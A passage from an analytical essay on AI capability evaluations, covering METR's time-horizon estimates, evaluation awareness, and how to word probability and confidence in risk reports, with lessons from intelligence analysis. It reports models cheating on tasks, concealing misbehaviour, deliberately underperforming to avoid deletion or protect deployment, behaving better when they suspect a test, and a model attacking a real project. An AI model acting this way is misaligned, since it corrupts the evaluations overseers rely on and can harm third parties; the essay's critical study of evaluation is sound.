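The estimate of 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum either, because any cheating METR missed is still counted as success. METR checks for cheating with software and human reviewers, but such checks are imperfect. UK AISI tested its automated monitor against known examples and still warned that its counts of cheating were lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admitted to cheating, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate in the same model.

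Cheating had also distorted an earlier result. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with exploits counted. The choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of about 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It thought Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks.

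The trend is weak evidence on this point because it shows what to expect of a typical new model, and an evaluation is supposed to test whether this model is typical. METR's conclusion therefore depended largely on OpenAI's scores. It was also narrower than OpenAI's, since it concerned "Critical", the highest level in the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims that Sol didn't reach even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, which METR's statement doesn't confirm.

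For the tests, OpenAI also gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. It had the right to review METR's post before publication. Depending on OpenAI for access is a smaller problem than depending on it for findings, because METR could observe Sol's cheating directly.

OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which Sol concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, taking it as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. The inference has some merit, since a company that hid or overlooked such incidents would deserve less trust. But Sol misbehaved fairly openly, so these detections are poor evidence that OpenAI would catch a more careful model.

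### The assurances behind the GPT-5 result

Evaluators can also ask a developer for statements that would expose a reason to distrust the results. METR did this for GPT-5 in 2025 with an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating.

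METR used these assurances to help decide whether to trust its own measurement of GPT-5, which was well within the range of its tasks. It had no measurement of Sol that it trusted, so it had to rely partly on the benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. An error by OpenAI would therefore do more damage to the assessment of Sol.

An assurance is most useful when the evaluator ties it to the finding that depends on it. For instance, a model's reasoning reveals less if training has taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. METR credited OpenAI with not training against its models' reasoning. An outsider can't confirm that by reading more transcripts, so a report that relies on the reasoning should also state the assurance and who gave it.

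By September 2026, METR's own tests had become a supplement to other evidence. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a small number of tests over 10 business days.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

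Even if the model doesn't cheat, a test can become saturated, meaning the model can do nearly everything in it. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model solved three of them, the Wilson interval for its true rate would run from 23% to 88%. The other 223 tasks mainly show that the horizon isn't short. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay on the same problem in Claude Opus 4.6's result, points out that the interval for the horizon should be lopsided, because the data constrain its upper end less than its lower end.

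"16 hours or more" is a reasonable way to report the estimate, but readers may take 16 hours as a guaranteed minimum. The interval goes down to 8.5 hours, so the report has to include it alongside the estimate. When METR added the result in May 2026, it also posted the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already pointed to the problem when it described the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

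A month after the Preview result, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on only 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper limit. It judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the expected trend, a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, and mistakes it had observed. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

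Observed mistakes of this kind can't rule out an ability, but they are worth reporting because they remain informative when the score doesn't.

The lasting remedy is to use harder tasks. In November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the update includes far longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Tasks like this leave models more room to fail, but people have to score them. Scoring takes time and scorers may disagree, so they need training before the model arrives.

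### How far the assumptions move the number

A time horizon also depends on choices about the human times. METR examined the effect of modelling assumptions in a March 2026 research note, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists among its recent work. Also in March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected published measurements.

Some of the choices have no right answer. For example, METR leaves people's failed attempts at a task out of its averages because the failures often have irrelevant causes. Including them would make the tasks look longer and the models more capable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much such choices matter. The table compares those results with the effect of METR's averaging method and the two cheating cases.

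| Change in method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Use the ordinary mean of human times instead of the geometric mean | Average human times about 25% longer |
| Include failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Count GPT-5.4's cheating as success | Horizon 2.3 times longer |
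| Count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success | Horizon at least 24 times longer |

For Sol, the treatment of cheating matters far more than anything else in the table. A report should therefore discuss it in the main text, and at greater length than the averaging of human times.

The trend in time horizons is much more stable than the estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but could not test one possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. In METR's note, one of the original researchers stands by the long-run trend but has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's published estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. This is awkward for safety decisions because a capability threshold concerns the level a particular model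 has reached, which is the less reliable figure.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a reassuring result worthless. In a test of propensity, the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In a test of capability, it may underperform on purpose, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining.

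Researchers have recorded models deliberately underperforming on evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and underperformed to protect its chances of deployment.

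An evaluator can search the reasoning for remarks like these, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. IAPS cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo likewise found GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such awareness far less than GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned in its system card that Sol might be worse at spotting tests, or might recognise them without saying so.

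*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. After Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during an AISI test in July, the researchers examined whether a developer could dismiss such behaviour on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

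### How much awareness changes behaviour

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's figure was 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

The two percentages count different things. AISI's includes cases in which the model considered the possibility. Anthropic's 43% includes only transcripts in which the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection.

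Neither figure measures how much safer evaluation awareness made the model look. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the system card for offering little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic acknowledged that awareness lowers its confidence in the results, and its *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. But without an effect size, readers can't work out how far to lower their own confidence.

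The formula for null results shows how much their interpretation depends on whether the model suspects a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, a test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't suspect a test, and a model suspects one 96% of the time.

| Effect of suspicion on the detection rate | Overall detection rate | Chance the model is dangerous after a clean result |
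|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.4% |
| Cuts it by half | 47% | 12% |
| Cuts it to zero | 4% | 19% |

A clean result may be strong evidence or almost none, even with the same 96% figure. Adding scenarios helps only if some of them don't make the model suspect a test.

The limited evidence available suggests that models look better when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being in a test in Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models. The size of the effect can differ between models, so an estimate from an older model can't replace one for a new model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push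 Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

Changing a model's internal signals requires access that outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators without this access may soon struggle to make rigorous claims about loss of control. An evaluator who can only send prompts can at least make the test more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

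Developers can also replay real conversations. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol write the final reply. OpenAI checked the method by doing the same with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the simulated rates of disallowed content with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. Replaying conversations is a good way to forecast common problems in ordinary chats, but few ordinary chats give a model the chance to do something catastrophic.

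### What to publish when the result is doubtful

The evaluator should publish the result under every scoring rule that a reasonable expert might defend, with an interval for each where possible. As with thresholds, the evaluator should ideally list the rules before testing, and date and explain any added later.

The report should then name the choice that changes the result most. For Sol, it could say, "The estimate is 11 hours if we count cheating as failure and over 270 if we count it as success." Readers can then see that more runs would not resolve the difference, but closing the loopholes in the tasks might.

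If the scoring rules lead to different decisions, the evaluator should give no headline number. With a threshold of 40 hours, for example, GPT-5.4's two point estimates, 5.7 and 13 hours, both fall well below it, so a headline of "about 6 to 13 hours, depending on how we score cheating" would be fair. Sol's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so any single figure would hide the disagreement.

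The report also needs to separate what the evaluator tested from what the developer told it. For Sol, the separation looks like this:

| Evidence | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon runs | METR's tests | Sol cheats often, and its horizon is uncertain |
| Other benchmark scores | OpenAI | Sol is not far ahead of other leading models |
| Long-term trend | Measurements of earlier models | A typical new model would not be far ahead |
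| Incidents during internal use | OpenAI | Sol sometimes conceals misbehaviour, and OpenAI catches some of it |

METR has since moved towards this format. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR calls the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Directly below, METR (2026) states that this judgement rests primarily on one of its own tasks, a constrained contest in training a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's questionnaire and interview. An evaluator that cannot describe evidence because it is confidential can still record that the evidence exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

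### Whether this leaves decision-makers with nothing

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and three estimates between 11 and 270 hours don't settle that decision. If the evaluator won't choose one, executives may pick the figure that suits them. One could argue that METR should have led with 11.3 hours, since it had scored earlier models by the same rule and readers want a comparison. Transformer made that comparison, placing Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

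But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the usual rule lowers a model's score each time it cheats and so penalises Sol more than models that cheated less. Sol may be more capable than Opus 4.6 but also more inclined to take shortcuts. A headline figure of 11.3 hours would have given decision-makers a definite number that could easily have been dangerously wrong by understating Sol's capability.

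METR also withheld less than the objection implies, since it published all three numbers and gave a judgement about the threshold, with its reasons. A decision-maker could use that judgement knowing that the time-horizon test had contributed little to it. If the developer's own information isn't enough to justify release, it is sensible to treat the ability as not ruled out and apply the stronger safeguards until someone has repaired and rerun the exploited tasks. A full time-horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks, but a rerun could start with the few long tasks that matter most.

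The objection does hold when an evaluator publishes nothing. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. In September 2026, its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without one. METR says that it has limited capacity and may skip releases, but readers can't tell whether it didn't test a particular model, hasn't finished testing it, or got a result it didn't trust. METR could make this clear with a short note beside each missing estimate.

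## Wording the overall judgement, with lessons from intelligence analysis

An evaluation often ends with results that support different conclusions, such as a score just below a threshold, a curve that is still rising, and a clean result from a test the model may have recognised. Someone has to summarise these in a sentence or two for the people deciding whether to release the model. Intelligence analysts have worked on the same problem since the early Cold War, and one of the first things they learned was that people can agree on the wording of a judgement but interpret it differently.

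### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent replied that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

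Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, even though they had approved the wording after some twenty specialists had worked on the draft. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same problem. A follow-up estimate repeated the phrase and said that recent developments gave it "added emphasis", so readers learned that the danger might be growing but not how high it had been to begin with.

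No attack came, but that doesn't show which board member was right, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen, and an event with a 65% chance still fails to happen about one time in three.

Kent thought analysts had to separate what they knew from what they judged. He used the example of an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph. The length of the runway is a fact. If every aircraft on the field is military, the analyst has strong evidence for the judgement that the airfield is "almost certainly" military. Whether the owners will extend the runway may be unknowable, since they may not have decided. Kent reserved the word "possible" for cases like this, where an analyst can't estimate the odds, and he banned modifying it with words such as "serious" and "distinct".

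Evaluators can sort their own statements in the same way. A score of 38% is a fact about the test. A claim that the model would reach 50% with more computing time is a judgement and needs odds. For a situation unlike any of the tests, the evaluator may only be able to say that a given behaviour is possible.

### Giving each word a range of numbers

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of common phrases. They dropped their first chart, which had eleven levels, because the evidence could rarely support such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five levels, each with a margin on either side: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%).

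Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and others argued that it gave language a false precision. Kent called these opponents "poets". He admitted they had one good point: many readers take only a general impression from a text, however carefully the writer chooses the words. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that the argument continued in the 1970s, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

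US intelligence agencies must now use the seven-band scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203. British government analysts use a similar scale, the probability yardstick, which also has seven bands.

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
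| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

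The UK scale leaves gaps between its bands, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it up or down. It also uses the phrase "realistic possibility", which is close to the one that caused the trouble in 1951 but now has a published meaning.

The two scales are similar, but other fields use the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for chances of up to 10% and "unlikely" for chances of up to 33%. A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst and only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. An evaluator who adopts one of these scales has to name it.

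The intelligence scales are also too coarse at the low end for catastrophic risks. The lowest ICD 203 band starts at 1%, so the scale has no words to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. The decision to release an AI model that could contribute to mass deaths may depend on that difference. Below 1%, evaluators should give a number or say that they can't estimate one.

### Why likelihood and confidence are different

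Likelihood is how probable the evaluator thinks a claim is. The confidence level describes how good the evidence for that judgement is, and so how easily new evidence could change it. An evaluator can judge a claim likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is weak.

The model in the earlier example scored 38% but seemed on course to pass the 50% threshold with 64 million tokens per attempt. The evaluator might judge that outcome likely, at about 65%. But no run used more than 8 million tokens, so confidence in the judgement is low, and a few large runs might change that estimate to 10% or 95%.

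Conversely, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. More evidence would hardly change that figure, but the next toss would still be just as uncertain.

Two equal estimates can change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. Suppose one model solved 7 of 10 tasks and another solved 700 of 1,000. Both results suggest a success rate of 70%. If each model then fails ten more tasks, the first rate falls to 35% and the second to 69%.

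ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" contains two measures of uncertainty, and readers may merge them or take the first as a comment on the second. A National Intelligence University study reports that senior officials' questions revealed this kind of confusion. Everyday speech encourages it, because people use "confident" to mean "likely". Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example of a fan who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, meaning that a win is likely, without indicating how good the evidence is.

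Agencies have not always agreed on how to determine confidence. The university's study found that the guidelines it compared all gave the most weight to source quality. Some also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. These factors carry over easily to AI evaluations, where the sources are tests, one assumption is that elicitation was adequate, and the deception might come from the model.

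Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that a single confidence level mixes three separate things: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates would differ, and how much the estimate could change in response to new information, which they call responsiveness. In survey experiments with national security professionals, each of the three affected participants' views of a proposed decision differently.

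Responsiveness is the most useful of the three for a company about to release a model, because the company can often choose to wait. If two more weeks of testing could move an estimate from 15% to either 3% or 50%, the delay may be worthwhile. If the evidence is poor but no available test would improve it, waiting won't help. "Low confidence" describes both cases, so an evaluator should also say whether further work would help and how long it would take.

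### What readers make of the words

The scales only help if readers know them. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested this with the IPCC's vocabulary in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the writers intended. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so "very likely" sounded less likely than it should have and "very unlikely" sounded more likely. Adding each term's numerical range to the sentence brought the answers closer to the official meaning.

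In a safety report, this error can make a reassuring finding sound more alarming than intended and a warning sound weaker. If evaluators write that a danger is "very likely" and mean 90%, a reader who takes it as 70% will think the chance of it not happening is 30% instead of 10%.

The position of the numbers matters too. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements using the ICD 203 terms. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, some could open a table of ranges in a new window, some could hover over a term to see its range, and a control group got no help. Interpretations matched the official range 66% of the time on average in the brackets group, compared with 32% in the control group. Neither the table nor the hover text helped much. A glossary at the back of a system card is therefore a poor substitute for numbers in the sentence.

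It isn't clear that words add anything to numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words alone, numbers alone and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers did better than words, with or without words alongside them, but using both did no better than numbers alone.

Evaluators could reasonably drop the words and report only the number. The argument for keeping the words is that journalists and executives will turn "about 15%" into words anyway, and the evaluator can choose better ones. These experiments mostly tested the general public, and a release committee might read more carefully. But Kent's board members were specialists who had helped approve the sentence they disagreed about.

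A clearly stated probability can still be inaccurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were often closer to 50% than their record justified. These results partly rebut the "poets" by showing that analysts can attach meaningful odds to difficult political questions. But they come from one country and cover only forecasts whose outcomes researchers could check. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable record yet.

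Clear wording didn't prevent a serious error by Kent's own office either. In September 1962, shortly before the Cuban Missile Crisis, it argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place offensive missiles in Cuba. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts this among the greatest estimating blunders in US intelligence history.

### How the caveats disappeared before the Iraq war

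In October 2002, US agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in under three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on authorising war. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. One cause was what the committee called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty, so that a suspicion could become a near-certainty.

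Suppose a conclusion requires three things to be true, and analysts think each is 80% likely. If the three are independent, the conclusion is only 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An analyst who treats each one as settled before moving to the next will be far too sure of the conclusion.

The agencies left out more of the uncertainty when they wrote a public version. The classified estimate introduced many of its conclusions with phrases such as "we judge", which marked them as opinions. The committee found that the public paper removed these phrases, making judgements look like facts, and did not name the agencies that had dissented. One of these was the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought there was inadequate evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

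Lord Butler's review for the British government, also published in July 2004, found a similar problem. The Joint Intelligence Committee had warned ministers about the limits of its intelligence, but the government's public dossier left those warnings out. Butler concluded that readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. The dossier also said that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, and Butler criticised it for not explaining what kind of weapon this claim was thought to refer to.

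Accurate wording would have shown decision-makers and the public how little evidence supported the main claims and where the specialists disagreed. It would not have corrected the intelligence itself, much of which was wrong.

AI evaluations face the same two dangers. Their conclusions often depend on a chain of assumptions, and most people will read a summary that somebody else wrote. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3 left out METR's expectation that more effort would produce higher scores. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing its own one-sentence summary that includes the most important limitation.

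ICD 203 cites the 2004 intelligence reform act among its authorities. Several of the directive's rules address failures like these. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and say what signs would change their minds. They must also state whether a judgement differs from the last one they published.

### The words in Anthropic's risk report

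Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains one of the most detailed public arguments about the dangers of a developer's own models. Its misalignment section breaks the argument into numbered claims, most of which include a word for likelihood or risk. The table lists several of them beside the ICD 203 bands. "Pervasive" misalignment here means misalignment across a broad range of situations.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording | ICD 203 range for the same word |
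|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities (abilities to evade oversight) | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Models have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| The specific training processes produced unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat unlikely | None |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | None |
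| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | None, because this isn't a probability |

The company probably didn't mean that there was up to a 45% chance of strong covert capabilities, but a government official who uses ICD 203 every day could read the claim that way. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists definitions from the misalignment section for terms such as "pervasive", "severe" and "known", but none of them gives a probability for "unlikely" or a level of harm for "low".

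The missing numbers matter because Anthropic combines the claims. According to thezvi, it treats each kind of risk as the product of three factors: the probability of the misalignment, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If "very unlikely" means 5–20%, as in ICD 203, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, the first and last factors multiply to 2–8%, before allowing for how harmful the misalignment would be. Few people would call a 2–8% chance of catastrophe very low. Either Anthropic means much smaller numbers, or it thinks that even severe misalignment would seldom lead to catastrophe. Readers can't tell how much each factor contributes.

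Anthropic bases its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each lead it to "unlikely". Its experiments with training models to misbehave and its review of the actual training each lead it to "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion only if they are largely independent.

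As an illustration, start with even odds that the model is misaligned. Suppose two of the lines would each reduce the probability to 30% on their own, and the other two would each reduce it to 40%. If all four are independent, their combined effect is:

(30/70) × (40/60) × (40/60) × (30/70) = 0.08, or a probability of about 8%

If they all repeat the same evidence, the probability stays near 30%. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. The lines of evidence therefore share at least one important assumption, so the true figure in this example would lie between 8% and 30%. The Iraq estimate had the same layering problem, but Anthropic states the shared assumption openly, and the first limitation its report lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

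### When a risk rating also measures doubt

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to thezvi, the company thought its claims supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had increased. Because the rating covers both the size of the risk and the quality of the evidence, a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less sure.

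Evaluators have a good reason to raise a risk estimate when the evidence gets weaker. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but allows a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 5%. The weighted average is 0.59%, almost six times the main estimate. Someone deciding whether to release the model should use the average, because it includes the possibility that the evaluator is mistaken. The report should still show both the main estimate and the average, and explain the difference.

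Press coverage can easily change the meaning of such ratings. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the February rating as a "very low" chance that the models would cause a certain kind of incident, but Anthropic was rating expected harm, which depends on severity as well as probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of losing 100 have the same expected harm, though the second event is ten times more likely. The article also attributed the higher rating to recent security incidents. That may be compatible with increased uncertainty, since incidents can reveal that earlier evidence was weaker than it looked, but the article didn't tell readers that uncertainty was part of the reason.

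On a different question, whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, Anthropic separated its judgement from its confidence in that judgement. It judged that its models had not reached that threshold, but disclosed that it was less confident than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the reason, that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This gives readers the conclusion and explains the drop in confidence, but they would still need to know how likely the conclusion is to be correct.

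Anthropic's earlier documents have similar problems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation of that phrase, which is that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. This explains one undefined term with another, "significant". Readers can at least tell from "not fully negligible" that they shouldn't round the risk down to zero.

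According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". No test can establish this with certainty, because the claim is about tendencies that nobody has found. Anthropic could more easily defend saying "We think it unlikely that the model has such propensities, and our tests would probably have caught the obvious ones".

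The scope of a claim can mislead as much as its strength. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that some statements in it covered only risks from failures similar to those found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also specified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. Both changes narrowed what readers could conclude, although neither altered a likelihood word.

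### "Plausible" and "cannot rule out"

METR, an external evaluator, used "plausible" or "plausibly" in two of its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's summary of its first Frontier Risk Report concludes that AI agents inside leading companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

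Neither intelligence scale includes "plausible", and some readers will take it as 10% and others as 60%. Much like Kent's "possible", it is fair to use when an evaluator can't give odds. METR also predicts that more robust rogue deployments will become "substantially more plausible" in the coming months. Kent wanted to ban modifiers like "substantially more", because readers learn that the odds will rise but not how high.

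METR worded its reassuring finding much more firmly, writing that agents "did not have the ability" to hide a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation. METR says its unusual access to models and company information let it drop the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. Better access is a good reason for higher confidence, but a finding about hidden behaviour is still a judgement. If METR thought such hiding was "very unlikely, below 5%", that wording would have told readers how much doubt remained.

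Another METR review separates the conclusion from the evidence well. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Reporting only that METR agreed would have hidden its criticism of the original evidence.

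Reviewers can also state the basis for their confidence before their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose at the top of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their work was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Readers therefore know from the start not to treat the review as an independent investigation.

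Developers often say they "cannot rule out" a capability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. The phrase suits a policy that requires stronger safeguards unless the developer can show that a capability is absent. But it gives readers very little information about how likely the capability is, because it fits a 3% chance as well as a 90% chance. A developer can use the phrase to explain its decision under the policy and include an estimated likelihood for other readers.

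A vague word such as "plausible" protects the writer, because no outcome can clearly prove it wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. The same advice suits evaluators, as long as they can decline to give an estimate when they have no basis for one.

### Building the sentence

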